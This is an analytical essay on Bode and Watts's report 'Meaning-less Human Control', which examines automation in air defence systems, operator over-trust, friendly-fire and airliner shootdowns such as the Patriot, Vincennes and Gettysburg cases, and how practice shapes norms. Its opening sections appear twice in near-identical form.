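# Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts's "Meaning-less Human Control": air defence systems and human control over weapons

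## The report's claim and the terms it uses

An air defence system detects, tracks and shoots down aircraft, missiles and other airborne threats. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that 89 states operate such systems. Many of the systems have a mode that, once a person switches it on, lets them select a target and fire without a further order. Ingvild Bode, of the Centre for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, and Tom Watts, of Hertfordshire University, examined what this leaves for the operator to do in *Meaning-less Human Control*, published in February 2021. They argue that decades of handing tasks to machines have made the operator's control meaningless in some targeting decisions, and that states have come to accept this without ever saying so.

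The Centre for War Studies published the report with Drone Wars UK, a British non-governmental organisation (NGO). The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust and the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme funded it. Bode also leads AutoNorms, a project funded by the European Research Council that runs from August 2020 to July 2025. In a notice also titled *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode (2021) wrote that the project studies how practices make norms. A norm here is a group's shared understanding of what behaviour is appropriate, whether or not anyone has written it down. Bode and Watts say openly that they want new international law on autonomous weapons. Their evidence is a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and a close study of several incidents in which crews shot down airliners or friendly jets.

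Bode and Watts's claim is narrower than their title suggests, covering only some specific targeting decisions, meaning decisions to engage a particular target at a particular moment. They do not deny that people control air defence in other ways, such as deciding where to put a battery, what it may shoot at and when to turn it on.

### The view that air defence is unproblematic

Most people in the debate on autonomous weapons had treated air defence as a settled case. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs that wants a treaty on such weapons, gave the most explicit reasons. In *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a set of questions and answers written for the Campaign, Docherty (2020) considered Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, and the American Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects warships. Both rely on sensors to find and hit their targets,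 but they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions rather than people, and a human can override them. Docherty concluded that they seem to stay within meaningful human control and that the final treaty would be unlikely to restrict them.

The point about munitions is weaker than it looks. Phalanx can also fire on small boats, as Bode and Watts note, and boats have crews. Larger systems are built to shoot down aircraft. But Docherty wrote about two missile-defence systems, while Bode and Watts criticise a view about air defence as a whole, so part of the disagreement is about which weapons are meant. The two sides are also political allies. The Campaign had asked for closer study of existing weapons to help decide what the standard should require, and Bode and Watts present their report as a response.

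### From radar contact to launch

An air defence system has four main parts. Radars search for objects and track them. A command module processes the radar data, plots possible points of interception and manages the engagement. Launchers hold the interceptors, which are missiles or shells that fly out to destroy the target.

The sequence starts when the radar picks up an object and the system calculates its path and speed. The system then compares the object with its approved engagement zones, which are based on the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft. Some systems add an electronic "identification, friend or foe" check to prevent friendly fire. The operators consult their rules of engagement, the orders on when they may use force, and someone or something has to judge whether the object is a threat. If there are several threats, the command module ranks them by criteria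 that people programmed beforehand. Then the launcher fires. In Bode and Watts's outline, operators take part in the assessment and the launch, but only the command module ranks the threats.

How much the operator does depends on the mode. In manual mode, the operator authorises each launch and manages the engagement. In automatic mode, the system can detect, select and engage targets by itself within preset limits, while the operator watches and can abort. Someone must choose to switch automatic mode on, and the reason to do so is that an incoming missile may leave too little time for a person to work through these steps.

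Bode and Watts also separate automated functions from autonomous ones, a distinction they take from robotics. An automated function runs through a fixed sequence of steps. In an autonomous function, sensor input determines which of several programmed actions the machine takes. Autonomy in this sense requires little intelligence, and even a robot vacuum cleaner qualifies. The boundary is blurry in practice, but the argument depends little on it because Bode and Watts think both kinds of function cause the same trouble for operators by making the system more complex.

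### Meaningful human control

Defining autonomy has proved a poor way to decide which weapons are acceptable, partly because governments choose definitions that suit them. The British Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", a standard that critics said was unachievable. Under that definition, Britain could operate Phalanx and still truthfully say that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

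In 2013, the British NGO Article 36 proposed meaningful human control, a standard based on what people do rather than how sophisticated the machine is. Roff and Moyes developed the idea from two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). The first is that a machine applying force without any human control is broadly unacceptable. The second is that a person who merely presses "fire" when prompted by a computer, without clearly understanding what is happening, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. They did not specify how much control would be enough.

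Two later documents tried to fill the gap. One was the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the paper that Docherty's questions and answers accompany. For the other, SIPRI joined with the International Committee of the Red Cross: Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, set out the measures by which people can control a weapon. Bode and Watts distil three elements from the pair:

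- The technological element is control through design, such as limits on the types of target, predictable behaviour, or a fail-safe that shuts the weapon down.
- The conditional element is control through the circumstances of use: where and for how long the system may operate, and measures such as exclusion zones that keep civilians away.
- The decision-making element is control through human-machine interaction, or how operator and system share the work. The operator has to understand how the system functions, supervise it, and be able to deactivate it.

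Docherty accepts Iron Dome and Phalanx because of their tight limits, restricted targets and override. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots classes the first two as operational components of meaningful human control and the third as a technological component. It also lists three decision-making components, which are an understanding of the surroundings, an understanding of the system, and sufficient time for deliberation. Docherty's case appeals to none of these, although the Campaign held that no component is sufficient by itself. Bode and Watts use this omission to argue that strict limits on design and circumstances cannot make up for an operator who is unable to judge the target.

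Bode and Watts are less fair to the other document, by Boulanin and colleagues. They write that neither publication treats air defence as a problem. Boulanin and colleagues do say that all existing autonomous weapons operate under some form of human control, but they also say that people supervise autonomous systems badly, and they illustrate this with examples from air defence. They also insist that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace measures that let the user judge a specific attack, which is close to Bode and Watts's position.

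A defender of air defence systems could still reply that human control should be judged by decisions made before the final seconds. Bode and Watts accept that control involves many people at different stages of targeting. If a captain expects missiles, knows no civilians are near, and thinks carefully about whether to put Phalanx into automatic mode, that may be all the deliberation the situation needs. Bode and Watts answer that limits set in advance can have effects nobody foresaw. When they do, only the operator is in a position to notice. I think the dispute is mainly about whether the earlier decision is enough, and the answer is probably different for a gun that fires at whatever is about to hit the ship and for a missile battery that covers busy airspace.

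## The report's claim and the terms it uses

Air defence systems detect, track and shoot down aircraft, missiles and other airborne threats. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that 89 states operate them. Many of these systems have a setting that, once a person has switched it on, lets them select a target and fire without a further order. In February 2021 Ingvild Bode, of the Centre for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, and Tom Watts, of Hertfordshire University, published *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of the role this leaves for the operator. They argue that decades of handing tasks to machines have made the operator's control meaningless in some targeting decisions, and that states have come to accept this without ever saying so.

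The Centre for War Studies published the report with Drone Wars UK, a British non-governmental organisation (NGO). The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust and the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme funded it. Bode also leads AutoNorms, a project funded by the European Research Council that runs from August 2020 to July 2025. In a notice also titled *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode (2021) described the project's subject as how practices make norms. A norm here is a group's shared understanding of what behaviour is appropriate, whether or not anyone has written it down. Bode and Watts say openly that they want new international law on autonomous weapons. Their evidence is a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and a close study of several incidents in which crews shot down airliners or friendly jets.

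Bode and Watts's claim is narrower than their title. It concerns only some specific targeting decisions, meaning decisions to engage a particular target at a particular moment. They do not say that nobody controls air defence. People decide where to put a battery, what it may shoot at and when to turn it on.

### The view that air defence is unproblematic

Air defence had mostly been overlooked in the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch raised doubts in 2012, noting that operators of such systems might have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Docherty (2020), also of Human Rights Watch, was less concerned in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a set of questions and answers written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. It discusses Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, and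 the American Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects warships. Both use sensors to find and hit their targets, but they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions and not people, and a human can override them. Docherty concluded that they seem to stay within meaningful human control and that the treaty would be unlikely to restrict them.

The point about munitions is weaker than it looks, because Bode and Watts note that Phalanx can also fire on small boats, which have crews, and many larger systems exist to shoot down aircraft. But Docherty wrote about two missile-defence systems, while Bode and Watts criticise a view about air defence as a whole, so part of the disagreement is over which weapons they are discussing. The two sides are also political allies. The Campaign had asked for closer study of existing weapons to help work out what a treaty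 should require, and Bode and Watts present their report as a response.

### From radar contact to launch

An air defence system has four main parts. Radars search for objects and track them. A command module processes the radar data, plots possible points of interception and manages the engagement. Launchers hold the interceptors, which are missiles or other projectiles that destroy the target.

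The sequence starts when the radar picks up an object and the system calculates its path and speed. The system then compares the object with its approved engagement zones, which draw on the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft. Some systems add an electronic "identification, friend or foe" check to prevent friendly fire. The operators consult their rules of engagement, the orders that govern when they may use force, and the object is then assessed as a possible threat. If there are several threats, the command module ranks them using criteria that people programmed beforehand. Then the launcher fires. In Bode and Watts's outline, operators take part in the assessment and the launch, but only the command module ranks the threats.

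How much the human operator does depends on the system's mode. In manual mode, the operator authorises each launch and manages the engagement. In automatic mode, the system can detect, select and engage targets by itself within preset limits, while the operator watches and can abort. Someone must choose to switch automatic mode on, and the reason to do so is that an incoming missile may leave too little time for a person to work through these steps.

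Bode and Watts also separate automated functions from autonomous ones, a distinction they take from robotics. An automated function runs through a fixed sequence of steps. In an autonomous function, sensor input determines which of several programmed actions the machine takes. Autonomy in this sense requires little intelligence, and even a robot vacuum cleaner qualifies as autonomous. The boundary is blurry in practice, but the distinction matters little to their argument because they think both kinds of function cause the same trouble for operators by making the system more complex.

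### Meaningful human control

Defining autonomy has proved a poor way to decide which weapons are acceptable, partly because governments choose definitions that suit them. The British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", a threshold critics called unrealisable. Britain could therefore operate Phalanx and still say it had no fully autonomous weapons.

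In 2013, the British NGO Article 36 proposed a different starting point, meaningful human control, which focuses on what people do. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, built the idea on two premises. The first is that a machine applying force with no human control at all is broadly unacceptable. The second is that a person who merely presses "fire" in response to a computer prompt, without clearly understanding what is happening, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. They left open what would count as enough control.

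Two later documents tried to fill the gap. One was the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the paper that Docherty's questions and answers accompany. The other came from SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross: Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, set out the measures by which people can control a weapon. Bode and Watts distil three elements from the pair:

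- The technological element is control through design, such as limits on the types of target, predictable behaviour, or a fail-safe that shuts the weapon down.
- The conditional element is control through the circumstances of use: where and for how long the system may operate, and measures such as exclusion zones that keep civilians away.
- The decision-making element is control through human-machine interaction, or how operator and system share the work. The operator has to understand how the system functions, supervise it, and be able to deactivate it.

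Docherty finds Iron Dome and Phalanx acceptable because of their tight limits, narrow range of targets, and override. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' version of this list, the first two are operational components and the override is a technological one. The Campaign also lists decision-making components, which are an understanding of the surroundings, an understanding of the system, and sufficient time for deliberation. Docherty's case appeals to none of these, although the Campaign held that no component is sufficient by itself. Bode and Watts use this omission to argue that strict limits on design and circumstances cannot make up for an operator who is unable to judge the target.

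Bode and Watts are less fair to the other document. They write that neither publication regards air defence as a problem. Boulanin and colleagues do say that all existing autonomous weapons operate under some form of human control, but they also say that people are bad supervisors of autonomous systems, and they use examples from air defence to show it. They insist that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace measures that let the user judge a specific attack, which is close to Bode and Watts's position.

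A defender of air defence systems could still reply that the final seconds are the wrong place to look for human control. Bode and Watts accept that control involves many people at different stages of targeting. If a captain has thought carefully about whether to put Phalanx into automatic mode, with missiles on the way and no civilians near, perhaps that decision contains all the deliberation the situation needs. Bode and Watts answer that limits set in advance can work out in ways nobody foresaw, and the operator then has to notice. Much of the dispute is about whether decisions made in advance are enough, and the answer is probably different for a gun that fires at whatever is about to hit the ship and for a missile battery that covers busy airspace.

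### Five levels of control

To describe the operator's role more exactly, Bode and Watts adapt a five-level scale from *Staying in the loop* (2016), a chapter by the roboticist Noel Sharkey on how people supervise weapons. An operator "in the loop" takes part in choosing the target and deciding to fire, while one "on the loop" supervises and can intervene. The last column below gives Sharkey's verdict on each level from *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), where he graded them for states discussing autonomous weapons at the UN.

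| Level | What the person does | Place in Bode and Watts's scheme | Sharkey's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Deliberates about a specific target before starting any attack | In the loop | Ideal |
| (b) | Chooses from a list of targets that a program suggests | In the loop | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| (c) | Must approve a target that a program has selected | On the loop | Unacceptable |
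| (d) | Has a limited time to veto an attack on a target that a program has selected | On the loop | Unacceptable |
| (e) | Nothing: the program selects the target and attacks | Out of the loop | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level (c), even though it looks like firm control because nothing happens until a person agrees. His concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. He relies on an experiment by M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendation became significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Defending a ship is a different task with a shorter deadline, but the time pressure seems unlikely to make people more sceptical.

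Bode and Watts argue that when a system runs at machine speed, required approval (c) can amount in practice to a time-limited veto (d). This describes the operator's state of mind correctly, but not quite the mechanism. If the operator does nothing, a system that needs approval holds its fire, while one that allows only a veto shoots. Sharkey objects to the veto partly for that reason, since an attack that goes ahead unless someone stops it undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. Speed doesn't remove this difference, but it does remove the operator's time to think, which is enough for Bode and Watts's purpose.

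Bode and Watts describe the levels of human control more consistently than they label them. The scheme classes required approval as "on the loop", but in describing the launch sequence they call an operator who must approve weapons release "in the loop". (Boulanin and colleagues also count authorising as an on-the-loop task.) A crew that approves every launch therefore appears to have weak or strong control depending on the passage. Official statements can be just as ambiguous. Lord Astor of Hever told the British Parliament in 2014 that even with Phalanx a human has to authorise weapons release, but he did not say whether that meant each engagement or only the switch into automatic mode. The operator's task and the time available for it are a better guide to human control than either label.

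### Two senses of "meaningless"

The title makes two claims. The first is that human control is meaningless in the moment, because the system works so fast, its tasks are so complex and the demands on operators are so heavy that operators cannot deliberate. The second is that control has become less meaningful over time through a series of small delegations. Bode and Watts use the Second World War as their point of comparison. The US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight corrected automatically for the distance an aircraft would travel before the shell arrived, but a gunner still had to keep the aircraft in the crosshairs. They consider this meaningful control, and say it began to weaken when supersonic aircraft and more advanced missiles arrived.

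Either claim can be true without the other. Control over a particular system may have been meaningless since the system entered service, without any decline, and control that has declined may still be good enough. The comparison with 1945 also makes the past look a little better than it should, because a gunner's careful aim would be useless against a supersonic missile, and the alternative to automation may be no defence. This does not make the operator's role meaningful, but it does make the decline look less like something militaries could have avoided.

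The full argument therefore depends on three claims, that delegation to machines has grown, that it has left operators unable to deliberate in at least some targeting decisions, and that states treat the result as appropriate. Bode and Watts infer the third largely from the fact that governments kept adding automated functions without rethinking whether they should. Growing delegation would not by itself prove the other two claims, because a more capable machine may still leave its operator time to think, and a military that knows its operators cannot cope may regard this as a fault it has yet to fix.

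## What investigations of shootdowns show about operators

A weapon's specifications reveal little about what its operators understood when it fired, but investigators of a shootdown can learn more by questioning the crew and reconstructing what was on the screens. Bode and Watts study four air defence systems that destroyed the wrong aircraft. Three shot down airliners. Bode and Watts base most of their argument on the fourth, the American Patriot missile system, whose batteries shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew.

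### The Tornado and the F-18

Patriot has an automatic mode and a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator authorises each launch. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces how crews came to use the automatic mode. Engineers adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system meant to counter the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more cluttered air, where objects are much easier to confuse. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to manage each step, and crews switched it on. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war. It then cut operators' training and let crews become less experienced.

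Late on 22 March 2003 (early on 23 March local time), a Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. Bode and Watts misdate this to 24 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic friend-or-foe query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

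The symbol was wrong because of how Patriot's computer sorts radar contacts into categories, a step known as track classification. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. Bode and Watts write that the algorithm "was trained on a data set", which sounds like machine learning, but the Ministry describes criteria that people programmed into the computer. That makes the failure easier to prevent, since someone could have read the criteria and narrowed them.

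The friend-or-foe check failed at both ends. The Tornado's encrypted system had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the aircrew did not know. The battery could have tried a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls operating without a direct link to headquarters "autonomous", a usage unrelated to machine autonomy. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the battery crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

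The crew were fully trained, but the Army had taught them the wrong things: to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. The board also concluded that if they had held fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had only a minute, and the doctrine encouraged them not to use all of it. However, waiting might have killed them if the Tornado had been a real anti-radiation missile.

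Commanders now wanted another check before anything fired, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. Patriot could then stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. By Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to hit, but the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot.

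An Army board recommended reprimanding the director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Commanders had deliberately put a human decision back into the sequence, but the person who made it did not realise that it was the decision to fire, which makes the case stranger than one of an operator trusting a machine too much.

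The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's whole performance in the war. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, at least eight successfully, and two friendly aircraft. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one. Bode and Watts write that this destroyed the battery, but according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the pilot bombed a radar. The Board blamed a friend-or-foe system that had already done badly in many exercises, and air defence systems that shared too little information with each other. It also blamed a "largely automatic" way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks, when in Iraq there were some 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. The Board wanted new software, displays and training to give operators more control.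 It still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success.

### The operator as monitor

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who had asked Hawley's laboratory for help, described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley, who had warned of this kind of failure in a 1992 paper. An Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything.

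According to Hawley, the operator's job becomes mostly watching once the computer runs the engagement, and people find it very hard to stay alert for a rare fault over many uneventful hours. A long run of correct results also persuades them that checking is unnecessary, so automation bias grows. Meanwhile, they lose situational awareness, their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will come next. When something goes wrong, they have to recover all of this at once, with skills that have weakened because the computer normally does the work. Patriot's automatic mode makes the problem worse because it is nearly all-or-nothing and gives operators few points at which to influence the engagement. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

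Bode and Watts build on this account, adding that an operator without a workable idea of how the computer reaches its conclusions has little basis for doubting any particular one. Patriot's crews did not know about the weaknesses in its classification or friend-or-foe checks, although the Army did. The Army treated classification errors as a software problem and kept promising that a technical fix was close.

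After 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. The restrictions were still in place in 2017. The Army added checks to the chain of command and began teaching crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But it did not make training much longer, and soldiers still moved on to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar mistakes still happened in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not go as scripted.

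### Three airliners

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The Vincennes had Aegis, a highly automated combat system. Its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The airliner appeared on radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51. All 290 people on board died.

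The crew told the captain that the aircraft was descending, when Aegis correctly showed it climbing. (Bode and Watts's account of the incident gets this right, but a later passage says the display "correctly" indicated a descent.) Pentagon investigators, whom Bode and Watts quote, found in 1988 that Aegis had performed as designed and that stress was probably a significant factor. But the system's design may also have contributed to the error. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and then reused the old one for a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, without the captain knowing. Anyone who looked up the old number would presumably have found an aircraft that really was descending. The incident also led to seven years of research and a redesign of the Aegis displays, which suggests that the Navy did not think the crew were the whole problem.

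The nearby frigate USS Sides had the same radar data but held its fire because its captain thought the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft. Bode and Watts point out that the Sides did not have Aegis. But only the Vincennes was in a gunfight, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of Aegis from the effect of stress.

Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 is weaker evidence about automation. A Buk missile destroyed it over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. A Buk battery normally has separate vehicles for radar and command, but this launcher was operating alone in a field. The crew probably had no link to civilian air traffic data and could not tell what they were shooting at. The launcher's operating mode is unknown. Bode and Watts quote an expert who described the Buk as automatic "after the launch starts", but this is little evidence of who chose to launch, or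 how.

Since Bode and Watts wrote, more information has emerged about the third airliner than about the others. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Bode and Watts relied largely on press coverage and official statements from the following days. Iran said that its operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, tried and failed to reach his superiors, and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts infer that the weapon, a Russian-made Tor-M1, was in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the computer would not have classified it as one.

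Iranian investigators later traced the mistake to a much earlier error in aligning the system. In their interim report of July 2020, they found that the system was 107 degrees out of alignment, as Binnie (2020) reported for the defence publisher Janes. According to the broadcaster DW, they attributed this to a "human error" in following the alignment procedure. Bode and Watts published seven months later but do not mention the interim report. Iran's final report, in March 2021, repeated the finding of misalignment and stated that the operator had fired without the required permission. In *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, Fox and Van Themsche (2021) gave the view of Canada's Transportation Safety Board that the explanation was plausible but that Iran had supplied no evidence for it. Iran had also not explained how the misalignment happened, how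 well trained the operator was or why communication with his command had failed.

Canada also had a forensic team examine the case using classified intelligence. In *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, 2021), the team judged a misalignment likely and thought the operator had failed to correct it over six hours. An error of about 105 degrees would have made an aircraft from the airport, to the south-east, appear to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. The team found that the operator fired deliberately, and it had no evidence against Iran's claim that he lacked approval. But it put much of the blame on officials above him, who placed air defences on high alert beside an international airport and left the airspace open.

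These findings fit the inference about manual mode, but they make flight 752 a weaker example of a machine outpacing its operator. The operator may have had only ten seconds with the airliner on his screen, but there had been six hours to notice that the screen was wrong. More time at the end would have helped only if he could have used it to check the screen against another source or get an answer from his command.

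| Shootdown | Time to decide | Mode | Main sources of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | Patriot generally in automatic mode, though the Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching | Broad criteria, failed friend-or-foe checks, poor communications, training to trust the system |
| F-18, 2003 | Hawley gives no figure | Automatic | False track, and an order whose effect the director did not realise |
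| Iran Air 655, 1988 | About four minutes | Captain decided to fire | Misread display, changed track number, combat stress |
| Flight MH17, 2014 | Unknown | Unknown | Probably no data on civilian traffic |
| Flight 752, 2020 | About ten seconds | Probably manual | Misaligned system, launch apparently without permission |

Only the F-18 shootdown is a clear case of automation displacing judgement, since the launch followed from a setting that the director had forgotten or never knew about. The crew that shot down the Tornado did make a decision, but the system showed them a false classification and their training discouraged doubt. On the Vincennes the main problems were stress and a confusing display, and the Buk crew probably lacked information. Shortage of time doesn't explain the pattern very well, because the Vincennes crew had the longest known time to decide and still made the wrong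 decision.

### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, and narrowly missed a second. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing anti-ship cruise missiles at the carrier's group, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for one of these missiles. The US Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later.

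The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes many of the investigation's findings. The ship's friend-or-foe system and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had both been failing intermittently. The people on watch did not know that the friend-or-foe system was not working, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators on the crew's "expectation and false belief" that both systems were fine. Investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. This looks a lot like over-trust, more than twenty years after the Patriot shootdowns.

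Yet the official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions neither faulty equipment nor over-trust. It attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge mistakes firmly enough. There is good evidence for this explanation too. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. Investigators held the captain responsible, finding that he had lost awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. But the Navy found that the friend-or-foe fault was not confined to cruisers, and it spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies, including in the software.

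### Human error, training or automation

One could accept all these findings and still conclude that automation is a secondary problem. Some organisations run complicated, dangerous technology with few accidents. Hawley's examples include nuclear submarines and air traffic control, where staff stay wary and expect surprises. Patriot units, by contrast, trained by rote and had too little time to build expertise. If better organisations can use such technology safely, automation does not have to impair operators' judgement. In a preface to Hawley's paper, the defence analyst Paul Scharre attributes the 2003 shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures. Hawley supports highly automated defence against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm human operators, and warns that trusting the system too little would also be dangerous in such an attack.

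Bode and Watts reply that talk of human error distracts from how the technology shapes the decision, and leaves people at the bottom of the chain of command to take the blame for design failures. The reprimand recommended after the F-18 shootdown and Iran's account of flight 752 are good examples. The Tornado inquiry, however, listed classification criteria, rules of engagement, aircraft routing and equipment among the contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Bode and Watts's complaint therefore applies better to politicians and disciplinary boards than to safety investigators.

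Training and automation are also hard to treat as rival explanations, since the US Army reduced training and experience partly because it was so confident in Patriot's automatic mode. An army could instead respond to automation by training its operators for longer, but it is unclear whether that would be enough. After 2003, researchers recommended new approaches to training, which the Army did not adopt, and Bode and Watts note that related training tests did not go as planned. Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training would mean for supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and he thinks it may be unreasonable to expect reliable supervision at all.

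Bode and Watts identify seven problems in their cases: over-trust, poor understanding of the system, poor understanding of the situation, too little time, too little expertise, inadequate training and the pressure of combat. Much of the direct evidence, especially on over-trust and training, comes from Patriot. Some of these problems would also affect the crew of a hand-aimed gun. On combat pressure, Bode and Watts make the fair reply that militaries use these weapons in war, so a role that only a calm operator can perform is badly designed.

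### The cases nobody investigates

Militaries investigate engagements that go wrong, as the Navy did in its 152-page report on the Gettysburg, but not those that go right, so it is hard to tell how common the problems are. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units, and the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of occasions on which a unit could have observed a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault could lead to a few deaths. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but neither measures how well operators were thinking, because the crews who shot down Iraqi missiles may have questioned the computer no more than the crews who shot down their allies.

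A few cases are enough to support Bode and Watts's narrow claim that human control was meaningless in some targeting decisions. They also call these problems characteristic of how modern air defence works, which the airliner shootdowns don't establish. They describe their cases as representative of others, including Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, but a Soviet fighter pilot shot that plane down. The repeated mistakes in Patriot's software tests support the broader claim better, because nobody selected those tests for having ended in disaster, though Hawley doesn't give an error rate.

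Their selection also leaves out operators who held fire when they should have shot. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark watched an Iraqi jet for an hour, and the captain decided not to engage. The jet hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The captain had far more time to deliberate than anyone in the table above. The US Navy responded to the attack by loosening its rules of engagement, and the Vincennes was following those looser rules a year later.

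## Whether use in practice has created a norm

After the shootdowns, militaries changed displays, training and rules, but kept adding automated functions to air defence. Bode and Watts conclude that a group of states has come to see the operator's reduced role as appropriate, although no government has announced this view. They call this an emerging norm. The norm's existence is the hardest part of their argument to prove, because no one can ask a state what it has tacitly accepted in the way investigators can ask a crew what was on its screen.

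### From habit to norm

Bode and Hendrik Huelss, then colleagues at the University of Kent, developed the theory before the report. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) objected to scholars' usual explanation of international norms as the outcome of open debate. In the standard example, states argued and negotiated about nuclear weapons for years, and new norms emerged. Bode and Huelss thought that norms could also emerge from practices, meaning patterned actions such as developing, testing, training for and deploying a weapon.

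They also thought scholars had concentrated on the wrong kind of norm. Fundamental norms, such as human rights, concern what is morally right, while procedural norms, such as efficiency, concern what works well in an organisation. A procedural norm can change the content of a fundamental one, or it can itself become the "right" way of doing things.

With Patriot, this process would not require anyone to decide that it is enough for operators to watch the system. Roughly, engineers would design a console that leaves the operator mostly watching. The Army would train crews to watch, and they would do so for years, usually without incident. Later engineers would treat this as the normal way to run a battery. When a diplomat then asked what human control of a weapon requires, officials would describe the job that already exists.

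In 2018, Bode and Huelss mainly proposed this as a subject for research. They wrote that autonomous weapons "may" shape norms, and used remotely piloted drones to illustrate how. They developed the argument into a book in 2022, and the air defence report added a case with a much longer history.
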